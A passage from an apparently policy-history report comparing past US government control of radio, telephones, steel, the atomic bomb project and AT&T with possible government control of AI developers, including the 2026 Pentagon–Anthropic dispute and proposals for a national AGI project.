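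The Navy's wartime control of radio solved a problem that the industry had not solved for itself. Several companies held patents on essential parts of a radio set, and each could block the others. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official, promised that the government would cover companies against patent claims, so they could all build the best equipment. The Navy also bought radio companies.

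Ten days after the armistice, a bill to give the Navy permanent control of radio reached the House with Wilson's support. The Navy had offended both the large companies and the amateurs, and the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department all wanted control for themselves. Legislators were angry that the Navy had bought companies without asking Congress. They shelved the bill and banned further purchases, and some called for the navy secretary's impeachment. A second attempt in July 1919 also failed.

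The Navy still did not want to return the radio industry to its old owners. It believed British interests controlled the American Marconi Company, which dominated the business. So it approached Owen Young, the general counsel of General Electric, about forming a new American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). American Marconi transferred its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. Under RCA's charter, only US citizens could be officers or directors, and foreigners could hold no more than 20 per cent of the stock. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then licensed their patents to one another, which created a monopoly with the government's approval.

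The Navy failed to get ownership of the radio industry, but it still decided who could own it and how many companies would be in it. That is a more plausible model for AI than permanent public ownership. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) mention in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have invested in Anthropic. A foreign-ownership limit like RCA's would restrict where an AI developer could raise money, even if officials never gave its managers an order.

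### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Wilson had taken each industry under a separate law. In September 1950, three months into the Korean War, Congress put a range of economic powers into one statute, the Defense Production Act. It had seven titles:

- Title I covers priority orders, and also lets the president make companies accept them and allocate materials, services and facilities.
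- Title II let the president requisition property.
- Title III lets the government expand production by lending to companies, subsidising them or promising to buy what they make.
- Title IV let the president control prices and wages.
- Title V provided for settling labour disputes.
- Title VI let the government restrict consumer and property loans.
- Title VII contains the general provisions, including the power to demand information from companies.

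In 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII of the Defense Production Act and let the other four expire, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The president could therefore no longer take property under the Act but could still give orders to its owners.

Officials use Title I of the Defense Production Act more than any other part. The government attaches a priority rating to a contract, and the company must fill that order before unrated ones. The company must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so that they prioritize the order too. During the Korean War, officials used the broader allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

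Presidents have interpreted national defence very broadly. They have used the Defense Production Act for both missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In October 2026 Donald Trump invoked it to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties now use the Act to subsidise favoured industries.

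The Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was close to expiring. Congress had set it to end on 30 September, but a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September extended it, apparently to 11 December, when the government's funding also runs out. As of 30 November, Congress had not passed a replacement, though Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another temporary extension was the most likely outcome. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would renew the Act for five years and amend it.

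Parts of the Act would survive a lapse. When it expired for some weeks in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, but the law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place rated orders under contracts they had already awarded. A few provisions are permanent, including one that protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act and another that lets the government review foreign investments.

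Under the Defense Production Act, the president's power over companies expires, rather than a company's charter as with the East India Company, so Congress can set new terms for the president when it renews the Act. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim used the need for renewal as a warning when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes their statement that turning the Act on American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

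### Truman and the steel mills

Presidential seizure faced its hardest test in the spring of 1952, while Title II was still in force and American troops were fighting in Korea. The steelworkers' union wanted a raise that the government's wage board had recommended, but the steel companies refused to pay it unless the price controllers let them charge more for steel. The union called a strike for 9 April. The evening before, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the government, much as Burleson had done with the telephones.

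Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike for up to eighty days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but Congress had passed that law over his veto. He could also have tried to requisition the mills under the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers said its procedure was too slow for the crisis. He relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised this seizure. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

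Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted a president's actions into three categories according to what Congress had done. A president who acts with the authority of Congress has the most power, because he can use its powers as well as his own. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where whether he may act can depend on events. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power, and his action is lawful only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category, because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had ignored them. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft factory during a strike, but he declined to treat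 that seizure as a precedent for Truman's.

Wilson's takeovers belong in the first category, which is why the Court so readily approved federal telephone rates in 1919. A president who seized an AI developer today would be closer to Truman's position. Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire and has not replaced it. A provision of the 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order, but Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and a court might not apply it to a company that sells access to software. Asking Congress for new powers would be legally safer. Congress took nineteen days to grant such powers in 1918, but the country was at war and the president's party controlled both chambers.

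### The reporting duty of 2023

The government first used the Defense Production Act on AI developers to collect information. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used Title VII of the act to make companies report when they trained very large models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies also had to tell the government how they protected the models' weights and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

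Republicans called even this duty an overreach. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the duty without a vote in Congress because it came from an executive order. It had lasted about fifteen months, whereas the Board of Control, which an act of Parliament had established, lasted more than seventy years.

Biden's order did set a precedent, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. It made it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But a power to collect information is much weaker than a power to compel work, and the legality of a reporting duty does not settle whether the government may use Title I.

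### Whether an order can change a product or its terms

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted those limits removed. Within days he dropped the threat and declared the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court has ruled on whether he could have used the Act this way.

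Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the demands that the government might make. The easiest to defend would be a demand that the Pentagon get the same Claude as other customers, but sooner. An ordinary priority order is enough for that, and the military already uses such orders for software and computing services. However, Anthropic had not refused to sell to the Pentagon, so this power would not have ended the dispute.

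An order to remove the limits on use is harder to justify. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms of sale. It could add that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no customer an unrestricted Claude. On that view, the government would be ordering a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow.

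The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic a little. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has written about the Act, notes that some agencies believe they can make a company accept orders for products it does not normally make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly.

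Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a sure case. Courts have become suspicious of officials who claim sweeping powers under vague laws. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, partly on those grounds. Officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so they have few examples to cite in defending it.

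An order to retrain Claude would have the weakest legal basis. The government might point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an old model with fewer restrictions does. Apple faced a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make it write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused on the ground that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, however, so the government would have a stronger statute against Anthropic. Anthropic could also argue that choosing how a model behaves is speech, which the government may not compel. The courts have not settled that point.

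The same statute fits computing capacity much better. A cloud company already rents identical machines to many customers, so an order to serve a government project first would not change the product and might not change its terms. If officials wanted to direct AI development through Title I, data centres would be an easier target than models. An order to a cloud company could delay an AI developer's work without requiring the developer to do anything.

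The government may not need to win these arguments. A company that disobeys an order risks criminal penalties, so Bullock expects it to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Many companies would rather negotiate. Baker writes that a power the government might have is sometimes enough "leverage" to get a result. Legal uncertainty can then help the government, because a company's managers have to weigh the chance of losing.

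### The telephone takeover as a precedent for AI

The telephone takeover seems to come up little in the debate about AI. Rozenshtein draws on the Korean War, the pandemic and the Apple case, but not on the 1918 takeover. Janson and Yoo found that many histories of the telephone industry did not mention it either. A technology case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School does mention it, but describes the takeover's aim as bringing telephones to rural areas. Burleson cared about rural service, but his case to Congress in 1918 was mostly about spies and strikes.

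The 1918 takeover of AT&T deserves more attention, because AT&T resembled an AI developer in ways that a steel mill did not. It ran a network on which much of the country's business depended, its technology was still changing, and it constantly needed new capital. Kingsbury told Congress that each new telephone required an investment of about $150 and that AT&T had installed 168,000 of them in the first three months of 1919, which comes to about $25 million. Vail's first fear about the takeover was that he could no longer raise such sums. Investors in AI developers might likewise stop paying for data centres if they thought the government was about to take control, and the government would then have to find the money.

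Janson and Yoo conclude from this that government control works best in industries such as water and gas, where the technology is settled and the network already exists. By that standard, AI is a very poor candidate. But the government controlled the wires for only a year, when materials were scarce and prices were rising, and it never tried to finance long-term construction. The case is therefore better evidence about short emergency takeovers than about a permanent public AI company.

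The telephone takeover suggests that existing managers would probably keep running the business during a short takeover. Burleson was suspicious of company presidents at first, but he came to take advice from one. Officials in charge of an AI developer would depend even more on its researchers, because researchers can resign and join a competitor. Most telephone workers had no competitor to join because the government controlled nearly all the companies.

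The takeover also reduced competition. Burleson found one system easier to direct than several, and the Navy reached the same conclusion about radio. AT&T came out of government control with higher rates, fewer competitors and the connection fee it had long wanted. A temporary takeover that merged AI developers, or gave one of them most of the available chips, could leave the merged or favored company stronger when the government withdrew. That should worry people who support public control of AI because they fear concentrated private power.

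The comparison is weakest on the issue that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. Burleson wanted AT&T to keep providing its existing service, and he never asked its engineers to build something they thought was wrong. Mackay did refuse an order, but it concerned who should manage some cables, and Burleson could replace him with someone who would carry it out. An official who ordered a reluctant team to retrain a model would have trouble telling whether the team had done its best.

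## The atomic bomb project and the government monopoly that followed, 1942–1964

Burleson took over a working telephone network, but there was no atomic industry to take over when the US government decided to build an atomic bomb. Through the Manhattan Project, the government paid for a new industry and hired private companies to build and run it. Congress made that industry a state monopoly in 1946, then let private companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. People who want the government to build the most advanced AI usually cite the wartime project, while those who want to keep the government out tend to cite the monopoly.

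### DuPont's one-dollar contract

General Leslie Groves took charge of the project in September 1942. He wanted the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium, one of the two materials that could power a bomb. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a Department of Energy history, he told the company's executives that no other firm could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

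DuPont was reluctant. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the research at the University of Chicago and concluded that, even if everything went well, regular production by 1945 was unlikely. The work would also tie up technical staff, who were already in short supply at the company. But DuPont did not refuse, and on 1 December Groves sent it a letter of intent.

Under the contract that followed, the government paid all of DuPont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. The company's leaders had insisted on no profit because critics had called DuPont a merchant of death after the First World War. The government would own any patents. In return, it promised to cover any losses or liabilities, at a time when nobody knew what might go wrong in a plutonium factory.

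DuPont also demanded complete control of the plutonium work, and Groves gladly agreed. The Chicago scientists who had led the research became the company's advisers, which they resented at first. DuPont then designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State, where the construction camp could house 51,000 people.

The government owned Hanford but could not make DuPont keep running it. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a replacement. The secretary of war pleaded with DuPont's president, who politely declined, and General Electric took over the following year. In 1950 the government needed DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The company agreed only after it got full responsibility for the work and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the terms were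 otherwise the same as in 1942, including the one-dollar fee.

### The other companies and the universities

The government owned most of the project's large plants, and companies operated them. The Nuclear Museum's *Corporate Partners* (2014) describes the most expensive gamble, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, designed to enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. An offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg designed the plant, and Union Carbide ran it. It cost $512 million and was a third complete before the designers had a barrier that worked. The government was also paying for two other enrichment methods in case this one failed. A private investor would hardly have financed all three, since the product had no market.

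Universities did most of the early research and continued to run important parts of the project. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb. The best uranium ore came from a Belgian mining company, Union Minière, whose director had shipped about 1,250 tons of it to New York to keep it from the Germans. He wrote to the US government about the ore in the spring of 1942 and got no answer for months. Groves's deputy bought all of it the day after Groves took over.

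Groves had little need to compel these companies, since they agreed to his contracts, but he had great power over everyone else's supplies. The project had an "AAA" priority for scarce materials, which put it ahead of other war programmes (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The project's funding was hidden from nearly all of Congress, and Truman learned what the project was for only when he became president in April 1945.

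### Owning the ideas

The government wanted to own the project's inventions as well as its factories. By January 1947, the project's patent office had recorded more than 5,600 inventions, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. The office filed about 2,100 patent applications in secret, covering everything "from the raw ore as mined to the atomic bomb".

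Part of the aim was to stop scientists and contractors from using patents to influence policy. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had invented the first reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his patent rights to gain a say in how the Army ran the project. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed.

The plutonium patents were harder to get. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of its basic work before it had a government contract, so the government did not automatically own the results. The inventors and the University of California both claimed them. The dispute lasted a decade, until a compensation board awarded each inventor $100,000. *Slow Neutrons* recounts how Fermi also fought officials over royalties for an earlier patent. The government had to negotiate for the rights to work it had not funded from the start.

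AI developers are in Seaborg's position because the government did not pay for their models. If a president wanted the weights, the owners would ask for far more than the $100,000 Seaborg received.

Secrecy worked less well than the patent programme. Everyone who lived or worked at Oak Ridge carried an identity badge, and by 1945 more than 5,000 guards and police patrolled the town. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949.

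### The monopoly and how Congress loosened it

The wartime arrangement depended on emergency powers, so Congress had to decide what would replace it. The War Department wanted a law that left the armed forces with a large role. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act gave control to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members.

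The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the only lawful owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly every plant that produced it. A company could not own a power reactor's fuel even if it had paid to make it. The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Information in this category, which lawyers later called "born secret", was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private scientist working alone, until the Commission released it.

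The Act banned patents on inventions that were useful only for atomic weapons. Wellerstein found that patent lawyers avoided the ban by describing bomb parts in general terms. One patent covers a pressure switch for any airborne explosive device, but its drawings show the switch from the first atomic bombs.

The Commission kept the contractors. General Electric continued to run Hanford and Union Carbide continued at Oak Ridge, so the government relied on private managers even though it held a legal monopoly.

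The prospect of nuclear electricity created pressure to loosen the monopoly. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower promised the United Nations that America would share peaceful atomic technology, and other countries were already building power reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Commission. It also let them see some of the secret data and patent civilian inventions. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them.

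Electricity companies were slow to invest even after private ownership was allowed. They worried that one bad accident would ruin them, and insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. In 1957 Congress gave the whole industry the kind of protection DuPont had once demanded for itself. The Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability for an accident at about $560 million and had the government cover up to $500 million of that.

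The last step came in 1964, when Congress let private companies own enriched uranium and plutonium. They could then buy uranium and pay the Commission to enrich it. The government kept the enrichment plants until the 1990s and never gave up its monopoly on weapons. Ending the monopoly on civilian fuel took eighteen years, even though Congress, the Commission and much of industry wanted nuclear power to succeed.

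### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known use of the Manhattan Project in the AI debate comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in the spring of 2024. That June he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He thinks superintelligence, which would far surpass people, would follow soon after.

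Between 1939 and 1941, the US government moved from neglecting the atomic bomb to a full-scale effort to build one. Szilard saw early that a bomb might be possible, but most people thought him alarmist, and Fermi at first received just $6,000 for his research. The government's position changed as experiments convinced more physicists. Aschenbrenner expects officials to change their minds about AI in a similar way after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could hack critical systems by itself.

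He also argues that the government ought to take charge, for three reasons. A company's chief executive should not command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world. Private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies' help. Finally, companies racing each other cannot easily stop for three months to investigate a worrying test result. A single project with a lead over China could use part of that lead to be careful.

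Instead of nationalizing AI developers, he says, the government might work with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. He acknowledges that so much private involvement would be unusual for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts of nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one. He says his main claim is about what will happen rather than what should.

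This flexibility makes the forecast hard to test. If defence contracts count as "the Project", part of it has already happened. But he also made some specific predictions, including several about computing in another essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

| Prediction | Expected date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models outperform people with PhDs at solving problems | 2025–2026 | Largely correct |
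| The world invests about $500 billion a year in AI | 2026 | Almost certainly passed |
| Washington seriously debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–2027 | Some proposals, but no commitment |
| Leading American developers merge their efforts | By 2027–2028 | They are still competitors |
| Congress provides trillions for chips and power | By 2027–2028 | It has not |
| The main research team moves to a secure site | Late 2026–2028 | It has not |

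Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts against evidence up to May 2026 and found the same split. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but the political ones had mostly failed or gone into reverse. For example, Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, suggesting that no one would. In November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

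A government project could still begin by the end of 2028. But Aschenbrenner expects advances in AI to drive the political response, and a demonstration much like the one he described has now occurred. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the American response, a voluntary scheme for pre-release access, which involves far less government control than the atomic bomb project did. The article concludes that the United States is not close to formal nationalization, but that a major crisis could change this.

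### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it (quoted in Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). This was the first recommendation in the commission's annual report, but its detailed suggestions were more modest. It wanted long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and cloud companies, along with the military's highest priority rating for the goods they need. The companies would have become favoured contractors, much as DuPont was, but would not have been asked to work for a fee of one dollar, as DuPont did.

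President Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but it directed the Department of Energy to use its national laboratories to speed up science with AI. It did not merge the developers or take over their models. Some of those laboratories descend from the wartime project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, traces the department, which Congress created in 1977, back to the Atomic Energy Commission. He thinks the analogy between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly", but that these institutions would still be useful. The Genesis Mission is closer to his proposal than to Aschenbrenner's.

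Others have considered how a real government AI project would work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is mainly about security, and asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether to have a project, but proposes ways to make one less dangerous: a technical board with the legal power to block the training of new models, a protected way for staff to object, and thresholds at which work must stop.

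The Manhattan Project had none of the safeguards Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was far from building a bomb, which removed the original reason for the race. One physicist at Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat, resigned, but the project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That July, Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached Truman. This history is a strong argument for the safeguards, if there is to be an AI project at all. It is much less clear that a president who thought the country was losing a race would let a board stop the project.

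Sam Altman heads OpenAI, one of the companies that a government AGI project would absorb. He said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but added that this did not look very likely.

### Whether a race defeats itself

Supporters of a national AI project assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which makes a race to build it look necessary. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if they are right, the race would also be extremely dangerous. China would have good reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. Racing would also leave less time to make sure that anyone could control the system. If the project did succeed, the few people in charge of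 it would have power that the courts and Congress might be unable to check.

They also argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so an agreement to stop is bound to collapse. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer to stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped too, so the problem is how to check. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, had expected a prisoner's dilemma as soon as governments could see a clear path to AGI.

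Which of them is right depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. A country that could control what it built would gain a great deal, and Levin and Maas's gloomier picture would apply. If it would probably lose control, winning would be worth nothing and both sides should prefer to stop. The atomic bomb is a poor guide because a bomb has no aims of its own, so American leaders in 1942 never had to ask whether they could control their weapon after they had won.

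Belfield's objections are more practical. He thinks a state-run project is very unlikely because the government lacks the money, legal authority and experience. It would have to buy the developers at a market price in the trillions or seize them without payment, which would meet fierce legal and political resistance. AI also accounts for so much of American companies' stock market value that a seizure could cause a crash. He expects the government to want willing partners, as Groves did with DuPont.

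Belfield instead prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modelled on the programme that built the F-35 fighter. He compares this with private development and a purely national project, and judges the national project the most secure but also the most likely to provoke rivals and the most open to misuse. He admits that the allied partnership would be the hardest of the three to achieve. He also notes that the F-35 is not an encouraging model, because the programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

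### The Atomic Energy Commission as a warning and a model

Opponents of nationalization prefer to cite the postwar years. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, calls the Atomic Energy Commission a "cautionary tale". He was responding to a proposal that the government own AI infrastructure and private companies operate it, the arrangement the Commission used for its plants. In a passage that OODA Loop reprints, Erwin writes that the Commission put weapons ahead of electricity, and that nuclear power could otherwise have made electricity nearly free.

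He is right about the Commission's priorities. It existed above all to produce material for bombs, and a government in charge of AI would probably also put its military needs first. His claim about the cost of electricity is much weaker. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, and changing who owns the plant doesn't remove that cost. Even after Congress opened the industry to private owners in 1954, they held back until the government agreed to carry most of the risk.

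The National Interest (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same agency. It presents the 1954 Act as a success because it let private companies develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and it recommends this history to people thinking about AI. But the Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. An agency tasked with keeping America ahead in AI would face the same conflict when a model failed a safety test.

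### What 0.4 per cent of GDP would buy in 2026

People who ask for a Manhattan Project for AI often mean a project of that size. The Congressional Research Service (2009) calculated that the original cost about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five years. In its most expensive year, it accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of US GDP.

Adjusted for inflation, the whole project cost roughly $34 billion in 2026 dollars. Taking the same share of today's much larger economy gives a higher figure, which better measures the scale of the national effort. Berg and Ho put 0.4 per cent of GDP at about $122 billion in 2025, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. If nominal GDP then grew by 5 per cent, it would reach about $32 trillion in 2026, and 0.4 per cent of that is $128 billion a year.

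Private companies already spend far more than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts American spending on software, computers and data centres at more than $1 trillion a year, almost eight times the project's peak rate. Much of that has nothing to do with AI, but AI spending alone would exceed the project's peak rate if it made up more than about 13 per cent of the total. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* cites a broader, worldwide forecast that AI spending could reach $2.5 trillion in 2026, about twenty times the peak rate.

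This overturns Levin and Maas's assumption in 2020 that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be effectively beyond the private sector. They also suggested how to tell when such an effort would be worthwhile. In 1932 no amount of money could have produced a bomb within three years, because physicists did not know what to spend it on. By 1942 they had divided the problem into parts that different teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas thought AI had not reached that stage, partly because rich technology companies were not yet spending heavily on it. Those companies now are, so by Levin and Maas's test they think AI has reached it.

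A government project would therefore need some purpose other than paying for the work. The purpose Berg and Ho suggest is to put the country's AI chips under one organisation, which they estimate would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have. If the project also spent at the rate of the Apollo moon programme, which they put at 0.8 per cent of GDP, it could train a model with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 by the end of 2027. They assessed what was physically possible and set aside whether the companies would agree.

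If the companies did not agree, the government would have to buy them. At $128 billion a year, it would need almost eight years to pay for each trillion dollars of company value. Groves did not have to buy out an atomic industry, because none existed until he paid for it.

### Expertise, customers and secrets

A government that wanted to build AGI would need to recruit people who worked elsewhere, as Groves did. His physicists came from universities and his engineers from industry. The historian of science Johnston shows how DuPont trained many of the first nuclear engineers at its plants, as authority passed from the scientists to the engineers. But a physicist who quarrelled with Groves could not leave for a competitor, because nobody else in America was hiring people to build reactors. AI researchers can, and many also own shares that would lose value if the state took over.

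Secure working conditions would drive some AI researchers away. Belfield describes cramped, windowless government facilities where staff cannot bring their phones and may need permission to travel to a conference. Security clearance often requires citizenship, whereas the Manhattan Project employed many refugees, including Fermi, who was legally an enemy alien for part of 1942. A government that applied today's rules strictly would lose a large part of the field's talent.

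Only the government wanted plutonium during the war, so DuPont gave up no other sales by working in secret, and it still had its ordinary business to return to. AI developers, by contrast, have many customers besides the government. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had close to a billion users and that Anthropic had annual revenue of $14 billion, compared with a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. Anthropic could therefore refuse the Pentagon's terms without fear of bankruptcy.

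Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He has an obvious interest in doing so, because the comparison is one of the main arguments for restricting sales of Nvidia's chips. But the number of ordinary people and businesses that use AI is good evidence for his view. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that if AI is part of thousands of products, the armed forces can keep their own uses secret without controlling the whole industry. They already do this with most of what they buy.

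The physical differences between bombs and AI models matter most for secrecy. A spy could steal a bomb's design, but the spy's government still needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which took years and huge factories to make. Whoever steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. AI methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Dubach points to DeepSeek, which came close to the leading American models in January 2025 with a much smaller budget. A law that made AI research secret by default would come after most of the basic ideas had been published.

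AI's nearest equivalent to fissionable material is the advanced chip. Belfield finds that the supply of chips is even easier to control in one respect, because only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making the best ones, while between six and fifty-nine manufacturers make each type of specialised equipment that nuclear exporters restrict. So a government that wanted something like the monopoly of 1946 would do better to control chips than models. But in 1946 the United States owned the plants that made its fissionable material, whereas most of the best chips are made in Taiwan.

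## The Bell System, chipmakers and defence contractors, 1913–1993

Unlike the atomic industry, telephones, computer chips and most weapons were left to private companies by the United States government. Except for the year when Burleson controlled the telephones, the government influenced these companies as a regulator, a litigant or a customer. AT&T kept its monopoly under government supervision for seventy years. The government was the chipmakers' first big customer, but they outgrew it within a decade. The largest weapons makers still depend on its orders. If government control over AI developers grows gradually, as some forecasters expect, it will probably look more like one of these arrangements than like the Manhattan Project.

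### AT&T's promises of 1913

AT&T had nearly all the country's telephones until Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, and by 1907 AT&T's share had fallen to about half. Its president, Theodore Vail, set out to buy the independents and refused to connect the rest to AT&T's network. The Justice Department objected, and in December 1913 AT&T's Nathan Kingsbury settled the dispute with a letter to the attorney general. He promised that AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents use its long-distance lines.

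AT&T gave up little by making these promises, as Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* explains. Customers of independent companies paid an extra ten cents per long-distance call, and the whole call had to travel over Bell wires. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold the same number of telephone connections elsewhere, so the companies swapped territories and stopped competing. Congress dropped the restriction on purchases in 1921, and over the next thirteen years the federal regulator approved 271 of 274 requests. By 1939 AT&T had 83 per cent of American telephones and 98 per cent of the long-distance wire.

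In *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, Pai (2013) called the settlement "a wolf in sheep's clothing" and argued that officials had protected AT&T's competitors without protecting competition. Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), drew partly on the work of Adam Thierer, who now opposes government control of AI. The number of telephones rose from 270,000 in 1894 to about six million in 1907, which supports Pai's argument. But hundreds of towns had two telephone systems, and customers of one could not call customers of the other. Vail's single network solved that problem. A law requiring the rivals to connect their local networks might also have solved it, without giving anyone a monopoly.

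In the 1930s Congress accepted the monopoly and regulated its prices. Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return on its investment. This gave the government a say over rates and profits, but AT&T still chose its equipment and research. It had little reason to economise on research, because telephone customers paid for it.

### The Pentagon and the 1956 consent decree

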